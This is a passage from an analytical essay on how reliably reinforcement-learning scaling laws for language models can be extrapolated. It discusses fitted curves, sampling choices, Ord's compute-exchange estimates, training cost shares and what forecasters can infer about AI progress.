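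*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an independent test from October 2026, compared the two laws on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. One run trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another added 5,000 coding problems. The researchers fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, for nearly twice the total compute. Both fits were very good, with an average R² above 0.99 across the benchmarks (1 is a perfect fit). After update 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent toward a plateau, so the straight line increasingly overestimated it. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but less so for coding and planning.

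The fitted constants from this study show that a good fit over a short range is weak evidence about the long run. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the untrained model scored 14.3%. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid and straight-line laws fit the scores up to update 200 almost equally well, with R² values of 0.979 and 0.976 respectively.

| Updates | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
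|---|---|---|
| 200 | 34% | 34% |
| 350 | 36% | 38% |
| 20,000 | 38% | 70% |

The forecasts differ by two points at update 350, which is hard to detect on a set of 30 problems, and by 32 points at a hundred times the fitted range. The sigmoid's ceiling doesn't settle the matter either, because it can depend on how one measures compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fitted ceiling was 0.485 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 with compute measured in updates, for the same scores. For the mathematics-only run on that test, both fits gave a ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint far beyond anything the researchers had run.

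The same paper derives both laws from a simplified model of training, in which the network first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out, and reinforcement learning makes successful strategies more likely. The derivation explains why the curves are smooth. But the proof covers a limited range of compute, and its error bound grows as the range widens, so it doesn't justify trusting either formula far outside the data.

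### Forecasting a larger model from smaller ones

Tan and colleagues took a third approach and fitted the failure rate L, which is one minus the pass rate. Their law is

log L = −k × log C + E

so the failure rate falls as a power of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* groups this with the log-linear law, but the line is straight only when both the failure rate and the compute are on logarithmic scales. If k were 0.1, each doubling of compute would multiply the failure rate by 0.93. A model that fails half the time would fail 46.7% of the time after one doubling and 25% after ten.

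In all, Tan's group trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The slope k grew with the number of parameters N according to

k = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

which rises toward a limit K_max. If N₀ were 10 billion, a model with 7 billion parameters would have 41% of the maximum slope, one with 32 billion 76%, and one with 72 billion 88%. They fitted this rule to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to forecast the slope of the 72-billion model, which matched the measured one closely. They also extrapolated individual runs from their early training steps with good results, and the same form of law fitted a family of Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

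This extrapolates across models, which the other studies did not attempt, though the largest model was only 2.25 times the size of the largest one in the fit. The rule also gives only the slope. The constant E, which sets the line's level, differs between models and has no formula, so a developer would still need some training results from the new model to forecast its pass rate.

The form of Tan's law is a more serious problem for long forecasts. A failure rate that falls as a power of compute eventually approaches zero, which implies a ceiling of 100%. Khatri and colleagues got the same ceiling from their power-law fit, but their model levelled off near 65%. The two groups used different models, problems and recipes, so Tan's law may well describe Tan's own runs correctly, but it would have predicted the end of Khatri's longest run poorly.

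### How many answers to each problem?

The closest equivalent to adding workers is to have the generators write more answers to each problem before each update. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this with about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The total number of answers is

total = problems per update × answers per problem × updates

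Sampling more answers per problem makes each update less noisy but allows fewer updates for the same compute. With 32 problems per update and a budget of about a million answers, 8 answers per problem allow 4,096 updates, while 512 allow only 64.

Runs with few answers per problem improved quickly and then levelled off, while runs with many improved for longer. The best number of answers therefore rose with the budget, up to a limit. On problems that the main model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 answers remained the best choice at the largest budgets, and 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was smaller, and 512 led to worse final results.

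More attempts make a model more likely to solve a hard problem. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 answers include a correct one in 8% of cases, 64 answers in 47%, and 512 answers nearly always. But 512 answers spread evenly over 64 such problems produce a correct answer for about five of them on average, while 512 answers to a single problem can help with only that one. Cheng and colleagues explain their result similarly, arguing that large numbers of answers per problem waste compute on problems the model can't yet learn from.

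*Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (January 2026) describes a small experiment in which going from one answer per problem to four cut the number of training rounds from about 200 to about 100. Each round used four times as many answers, so training took about twice as many in total. The pass rate on test problems did not improve. The model had reached a pass rate of nearly 1 on its training problems, so there was probably little left to learn from them. Cheng and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect. With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 answers per problem, but with 500 problems it peaked at 256, and larger numbers led to overfitting.

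Khatri and colleagues varied the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 while keeping the batch size fixed, and saw little difference. This doesn't contradict the *IsoCompute* results, because the range was much narrower. Together, the experiments suggest that extra answers help when the batch would otherwise be too noisy and there are enough problems. The robot experiments showed roughly the same pattern for extra environments.

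It is less clear whether a developer could calculate the best number of answers in advance. Cheng and colleagues define a predictable law as one that can be fitted at small budgets and extended to larger ones, but they fitted their curves for the best number of answers to the best results across their range of budgets. The direction of the trend is predictable, since it held across the three models and under two other training methods. The number at which it saturated has to be measured, because it changed with the model, the difficulty of the problems and the size of the problem set.

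### Twice the compute instead of a hundred times

The language-model forecasts extend to about twice the compute of the fitted runs, or nearly three times for Scout, compared with 100 times in Zheng and colleagues' game experiments. Much of this difference is due to the compute that longer forecasts would take to test. Testing a hundredfold extrapolation from the 100,000-GPU-hour run would take 10 million GPU-hours. Testing one within that run would mean fitting only the first 1,000 GPU-hours, all of which Khatri and colleagues exclude from their fits.

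The two kinds of experiment also scale different things. Zheng's group enlarged the network along with the budget, whereas Khatri's group and the October study trained a fixed model for longer. With the model fixed, performance should plateau, as it does under Hilton and colleagues' formula for games. A developer planning to spend a hundred times more on reinforcement learning would presumably start with a larger pretrained model. None of these fits covers that combination of a larger pretrained model and a much larger budget, although Tan's rule for the slope is a step toward it.

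The language-model forecasts have an advantage over forecast Elo ratings because a pass rate is meaningful on its own. A forecast of 0.645 means the model is expected to answer 64.5% of such problems correctly.

### What a pass rate on familiar problems leaves out

Khatri, Tan and Cheng all fitted their laws to results on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. This is the right way to test whether training is predictable, and Hoffmann and colleagues did much the same with text, but it is a narrow measure of what a model can do. The October study tested two models on other kinds of task after training them on the same mathematics problems.

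| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5% → 87.4% | 80.9% → 82.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Both models improved at mathematics, but they moved in opposite directions on planning and tool use. A curve fitted to the mathematics results would not have predicted the direction for either model. Tan and colleagues likewise found steady gains on mathematics tests outside their training set, almost none in programming and science, and losses on logic puzzles for the larger models. Results on nearby tasks were better in Khatri and colleagues' study, where AIME scores rose along with the pass rate on held-out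 problems. But runs with small batches stopped improving on outside tests while that pass rate was still rising.

The effect of training also depends on the number of attempts per problem. With one attempt, mathematics training raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, the untrained model solved 90.0% of the problems at least once and the trained model 83.3%. On a planning puzzle that the untrained model rarely solved, training raised both scores. The trained model used fewer distinct methods per question (2.66 on average, against 3.24), which may partly explain why it solved fewer AIME problems with 1,024 attempts. Adding generators that run the trained policy would not bring back the methods it has dropped.

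These academic runs are all small by the standards of the leading companies. The largest used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, though on newer GPUs. Khatri and colleagues leave training on multi-turn and agentic tasks to future work. These tasks resemble the long games on which the fitted laws are least tested, because the environment takes time to respond and the reward may come only after many steps.

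## What can forecasters of AI progress infer from this evidence?

The fitted laws for language models have held at up to about twice the compute of the runs used to fit them, or nearly three times for one larger model. Forecasters want to predict much further ahead, and for the leading models they have little evidence beyond the charts that companies publish at product launches. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used such charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) to estimate the effect of adding more reinforcement learning compute. He concluded that the gains that take little compute are nearly exhausted.

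### Two slopes on OpenAI's charts

A developer pays for training compute once but for inference compute every time someone uses the model. Inference compute grows with the length of the reasoning the model writes before answering. When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against reinforcement learning compute and the other against inference compute. The horizontal axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but a later version, which Ord reproduces, shows that both cover a factor of 100.

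Over a 100-fold increase in compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference, or 30 points per tenfold increase, and from about 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 (100²) times the reinforcement learning compute.

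The slopes come from the chart, but the 10,000 is rounded. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,300 times as much compute. At 15 points it takes 10,000 times as much, and a reader can't reliably tell 15 from 16.5 on a chart like this. A second chart, from the launch of o3, covers four tenfold increases on another version of AIME, three from o1's training and one from o3's. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which gives a factor of 7,400 for the same 60-point gain. A factor of several thousand is a fair reading of both charts.

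The o3 chart draws one line through results from two models, o1 and o3. If OpenAI improved its training method or its training problems between them, those improvements produced part of the last gain on the chart, and compute alone contributed less than the line suggests.

The two slopes also give an exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference compute. If reinforcement learning has half the slope, ten times as much of it is worth about 3 times (√10) the inference compute. Ord checked this against a chart of o1 and o3 at several answer lengths. After roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, a separate observation that agrees with the rule. He adds that GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on two other benchmarks, one of science questions and one of software repairs. But the GPT-5 result can't help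 confirm the rule, because Ord doesn't know how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received and infers a tenfold increase from the rule itself.

The slope for inference has broader support than the slope for reinforcement learning, which comes from one company's models on two versions of one exam. The scores of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME and of a range of OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles also rose at a rate that would take them from 20% to 80% with 100 times the tokens, although Ord notes that scores for other combinations of model and benchmark level off earlier or rise more slowly.

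He attributes the difference to reinforcement learning mostly teaching a model to make good use of longer answers. When both wrote answers of the same length, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.6, which Anthropic probably built it from. Most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which users have to pay for with every question.

### Where the millionfold figure comes from

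Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord estimates how much more reinforcement learning compute would bring the same improvement as one of these steps. Citing Jones's study of Hex and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson, he takes 100 times the training compute to be worth roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. By the rule from OpenAI's charts, matching 1,000 times the inference compute takes 1,000², or a million, times the reinforcement learning compute.

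The first of these rates does not come from OpenAI's charts, and the Hex study gives a lower one. In that study, ten times the training replaced about fifteen times the search, so a hundredfold increase in training would replace a 225-fold increase in search. If reinforcement learning takes twice as many tenfold steps as inference, that corresponds to 225², or about 50,000, times the reinforcement learning, which is a twentieth of the million-fold estimate. The estimate is just as sensitive to the second rate. If reinforcement learning took only one and a half times as many tenfold steps as inference, 1,000 times the inference would correspond to about 32,000 times the reinforcement learning.

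Jones's agents also learned entirely by reinforcement learning, yet on AIME, ten times as much reinforcement learning seems to help only as much as using three times as many tokens. Two domains that differ this much are a poor basis for estimating a rate for general capability.

The figure can't refer to AIME scores either, because the line on the o3 chart would reach 100% after only another sixfold increase in compute. Ord is estimating a gain in capability across many tasks. He has no training curve for that gain and calls his estimate an educated guess. He also estimates that companies had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold by November 2025. By his own conversion, all of that growth produced a gain equal to one step between GPT generations.

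### What another tenfold increase costs

The argument about cost is on firmer ground because it is mostly arithmetic. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of all training compute, ten times as much of it multiplies the total by

(1 − s) + 10s = 1 + 9s

| Share before | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 9% |
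| 10% | 1.9 times | 53% |
| 25% | 3.25 times | 77% |
| 50% | 5.5 times | 91% |
| 90% | 9.1 times | 99% |

A developer who spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that part by 100 and only double the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that by nearly ten. Ord uses this to explain why the gains from o1 to o3 looked so good, because OpenAI got them with perhaps a tenth more training compute.

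Whether to do ten times as much reinforcement learning depends on what the same gain would cost through inference. By the exchange rate above, tripling inference gives the same gain as multiplying reinforcement learning by ten. If a company spends as much on running its models as on training them, tripling inference adds twice the training budget to its spending. Multiplying reinforcement learning by ten adds 9s times the training budget, where s is reinforcement learning's share of that budget. The two cost the same when s is about 22%, and below that share, more reinforcement learning is cheaper. If the company spends twice as much on running its models as on training them, the break-even share rises to 44%. A forecaster therefore needs to know reinforcement learning's share of the training budget as well as the slope.

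In October 2025, Ord's original essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, allowed for one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. A month later, the paper allowed for a further 10 or 100 times. The difference between these estimates is a reasonable measure of how uncertain the starting point is.

### What companies have disclosed about the share

Few companies have published enough to calculate reinforcement learning (RL) compute as a share of pretraining compute. DeepSeek did in early 2025, and the share for R1-Zero was 3.75%. In June of that year, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. A month later, a chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested the two were about equal. In November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close, though this was his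 own judgment and not something the companies had disclosed.

*Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) is the clearest statement from that year, though it comes from a smaller company, Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model and used more compute for post-training than for pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was reinforcement learning, the earlier version had used at least 5% as much compute for it as for pretraining, and the twentyfold increase roughly doubled the total. Another twentyfold increase would multiply the total by more than ten. Cursor's base model may have been much smaller than those of the leading laboratories, so the share of its compute that went to reinforcement learning is a poor guide to theirs.

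Even if forecasters knew reinforcement learning's share of compute, that would not directly give them its share of cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of the operations its GPUs could theoretically perform, and that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20%, because generating answers uses the chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as many GPU-hours as pretraining for the same number of operations. If it accounted for 10% of the operations, it would account for about 18% of the cost.

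The same analysis gives a reason to think companies could afford at least one expensive tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's in later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If final runs are a tenth of the budget and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies their cost by 5.5, the research budget grows by 45%, provided spending on experiments stays the same. A second tenfold increase would bring it to nearly six times its original size. The estimates have wide error bars and cover three companies, but they suggest that the barrier comes one tenfold increase later than the cost of a single run implies.

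### Can better methods change the slope?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. Its main objection is that the slope of the reinforcement learning line is not fixed. In one published comparison, the line for a better training recipe rose more than twice as steeply as the line for plain GRPO on similar benchmarks, though both used far less compute than o1 or o3.

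Forecasts depend heavily on whether a new method shifts the line or changes its slope. A method that does the same job with half the compute moves the whole line to the left, which adds 5 points once at 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute. A method that doubles the slope cuts the 10,000-fold requirement to 100-fold and would make reinforcement learning as good a use of compute as inference. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI had little reason to save compute when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the total. The early charts therefore probably understate what a careful developer could achieve. No leading laboratory has published a chart that would show whether the slope has changed since then.

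Saturation is a weaker objection than it seems. Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so equal progress looks smaller near the top, but the odds (successes divided by failures) avoid this problem. In o1's charts, a tenfold increase in inference multiplied the odds by about 4, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplied them by about 2. Two doublings make a factor of 4, so the half-slope rule still holds when progress is measured in odds, mainly because both lines are centered near 50%. The correction matters more when comparing models at different pass rates. Doubling the odds takes a model from 50% to 67%, but takes a model at 90% only to about 95%, so a forecaster who looks at percentage points would wrongly conclude that returns had collapsed.

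AIME is also one narrow test, and companies may have stopped concentrating on it. According to Epoch AI, much of the work since o3 has gone into applying reinforcement learning to new domains. If a developer that had trained only on mathematics multiplied its compute by ten and spread it evenly over five domains, mathematics would get twice its old compute and gain about 5 points on AIME. The other four domains would also improve, having had no training before. Someone who watched only AIME would conclude that the tenfold increase had little effect.

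Models may also improve at tasks they were not trained for. Patel and Kourabi give the example of o3, which can work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about details, although OpenAI did not explicitly train it to do this. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* argues that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so post-training and reinforcement learning compute drove 18 months of OpenAI's progress. If so, reinforcement learning has done much more than raise exam scores. But the claim covers every kind of post-training, and the later models also wrote longer answers, so it does not show how much the reinforcement learning compute contributed.

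The evidence is mixed on whether gains carry over to other tasks. A source interviewed by Big Technology said there was proof of some generalization but also "fundamental limitations", and the October study of Qwen and Gemma found that mathematics training could raise or lower scores on planning and tool use. Forecasters therefore can't simply assume a gain on tasks outside the training set.

The high cost of long answers may also be temporary. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year. At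 that rate, six to nine months of falling costs would offset the threefold increase in tokens that matches one tenfold step in reinforcement learning, and two to three years would offset a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability.

Developers can also adjust the length of answers. According to *Life After Llama*, a report on Meta's Muse Spark, Meta penalized the model for excessive reasoning during training. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. These changes show that the number of tokens a model uses at a given level of capability can fall as well as rise, but they don't refute the claim that reinforcement learning improves capability through longer reasoning.

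### How much progress came from compute?

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, collected published training curves and defined an algorithm's sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples it needs to reach a given score. Sample efficiency on Atari games doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score.

The largest projects also used far more data. DQN used 200 million frames per game in 2015, while the biggest later runs used 90 billion, a 450-fold increase equivalent to 47.6 years of continuous play. The best median score on the 57 games doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with 200 million frames. Over four years, those rates give increases of 16-fold and a little over fourfold. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from extra samples, although the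 trend lines rest on few points.

Part of the other half also came from compute rather than algorithmic progress. A method can save data by training more often on each transition or by using a larger network. One retuned version of Rainbow needed less than a tenth of the data to reach the same median score on a smaller set of games, by updating its network more often. Dorner cites a 32-fold increase in compute per sample for a change of this kind. A run with a tenth of the data and 32 times the compute per sample uses about three times as much compute in total, so its sample efficiency improves tenfold while its compute efficiency gets worse.

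Dorner doesn't think this accounts for most of the trend, because the DQN variants that dominate it kept the same network size and mostly added little compute. Scores over time depend on at least the number of samples, the compute per sample and the quality of the methods. A forecaster who credits the whole trend to compute will expect too much from the next data center and too sharp a slowdown when compute stops growing.

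Extrapolating trends in sample efficiency over time can also go badly wrong. On one simulated walking task, sample efficiency doubled every five months. If that trend continued, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years, which Dorner calls most likely impossible.

### Progress since the forecast

Broad measures of capability kept rising after GPT-5. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the earlier rate. Its data end in December 2025, about a month after Ord's paper, so they cover little of the period since then.

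The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). The exact increase is unknown because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and, in March, lowered some recent values by up to 20%.

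These trends are evidence against a stall in progress within a year of GPT-5, but Ord did not predict one. He allowed for one or two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning and expected later gains to come from longer reasoning. A rising index is compatible with his view and with the opposite view, that better algorithms and training tasks have made reinforcement learning much more efficient. To choose between them, a forecaster would need to know how much compute each model received for reinforcement learning and how its score changed at a fixed number of tokens. The leading companies publish some of these scores but hardly any of the compute figures.

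The FrontierMath comparison shows what such a test could look like. GPT-5.2 needed about 8.6 times fewer tokens than o4-mini for the same accuracy. Under the exchange rate from the o1 and o3 charts, that reduction would take about 75 times as much reinforcement learning. A 75-fold increase in eight months seems unlikely unless reinforcement learning still made up a very small share of training compute. Better methods or a better pretrained model therefore probably account for much of the gain, though this is a guess without the compute figures.

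Companies also rarely change one thing at a time. Cursor attributes the gains of its later Composer 2.5 to a combination of more training, more complex environments and new learning methods. It is training a much larger successor from scratch with ten times the total compute. If that model does well, forecasters will learn that scaling everything at once worked, but not how quickly performance improves with reinforcement learning compute alone.

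### Where ten times more experience would come from

The cost calculation assumes that a developer can always turn compute into useful experience. This was nearly true for Atari, because the simulators were fast and exact and each game supplied its own score. DQN took 9.5 days to train on 200 million frames, whereas MuZero, a later system, processed 20 billion in 12 hours using tens of specialized chips.

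Language models need checkable tasks to train on. Patel and Kourabi observe that o1 gained most in domains where answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Tasks that involve software take longer to produce. Big Technology reports that to train a model to use a banking website, developers have to build a copy that responds correctly to almost every step a user might take. Spending ten times the compute on the same tasks eventually leads to overfitting, as Tan and colleagues found after 100 repetitions. Forecasters of compute should therefore also forecast the supply of tasks, which depends on human labor and on how well models can write their own tasks.

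Generating the experience is the other constraint. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take a model more than a million output tokens. If the only feedback is success or failure, one attempt provides at most one bit of information, which happens when the model succeeds half the time. It provides about 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%. Pretraining gives feedback on every token, so the essay estimates that reinforcement learning on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per operation.

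This would make long tasks need far more compute, but it can't by itself explain a flat slope. If every attempt needs a million times more compute than it should, the curve of performance against compute moves to the right without changing shape. The slope falls only if attempts become less informative for the compute they use as training proceeds, for example because the model's answers get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute gives only ten times the updates. The line on a logarithmic chart is then half as steep as it would be with answers of constant length. This may partly explain why o1's training line was so flat. It would also mean that a developer who controls the length of answers could recover some of the slope, which is consistent with the effort to make reasoning shorter.

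Bits are also an imperfect measure of what a model learns. A token of ordinary text may carry several bits that hardly affect the model's abilities, while one bit about which of two proof strategies works may improve them far more. Hilton and colleagues found that longer horizons raise the data needed without changing the exponent much, which also suggests a shift in the curve more than a change in its slope, though their task involved no exploration.

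### Which extrapolations the evidence supports

A forecaster should first decide what quantity to predict, because the tests have succeeded over very different ranges for different measures.

| Quantity | Range that tests support | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on problems like the training problems, with the same model and a stable recipe | About twice the compute already used | Usually a few points, more for coding and planning |
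| Data needed to reach a known score in simulated robot tasks | A little beyond the fitted settings | About 18% |
| Rating based on wins in one game, with the network and batch growing with the budget | 10 to 100 times the fitted compute | Equal to about 0.6 to 1.2 doublings of compute, and too high at 100 times |
| Reinforcement learning compute that matches extra inference on AIME | The 10,000-fold range of OpenAI's own charts | A factor of two or more, for one company's models |
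| General capability after a millionfold increase | None | Unknown |

Most of the evidence for the first row comes from Khatri and colleagues. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains that such fits predict the last stretch of a run from its earlier part, which is very far from the power laws of pretraining. A developer can use a fit to decide whether to continue a run, but an outsider can't use it to predict what next year's model will do, because each new recipe or model needs a new fit and next year's model will start from a different pretrained network.

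The exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference is useful as a rough estimate for mathematics. A tenfold increase is worth perhaps 15 points on AIME for a model near the middle of the scale, or a doubling of the odds anywhere on it. Multiplying this rate by one from a different domain is unreliable because the errors multiply too. When two formulas fit the same runs equally well, as the sigmoid and the straight line did in the October study, the gap between their forecasts is a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. If the gap is 32 points, the runs don't support a forecast at that distance.

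Forecasts of training compute can extend further than forecasts of capability, because they need only reinforcement learning's present share of that compute and the arithmetic above. A forecaster who doesn't know the share should try several values. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 1.45 if the share is 5% and by 5.5 if it is 50%, an almost fourfold difference.

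Forecasters can use experiments that only add workers, such as Ape-X, to predict training time, but not how performance changes with compute. When rewards are rare, even a long series of flat results is no basis for extrapolating in either direction.
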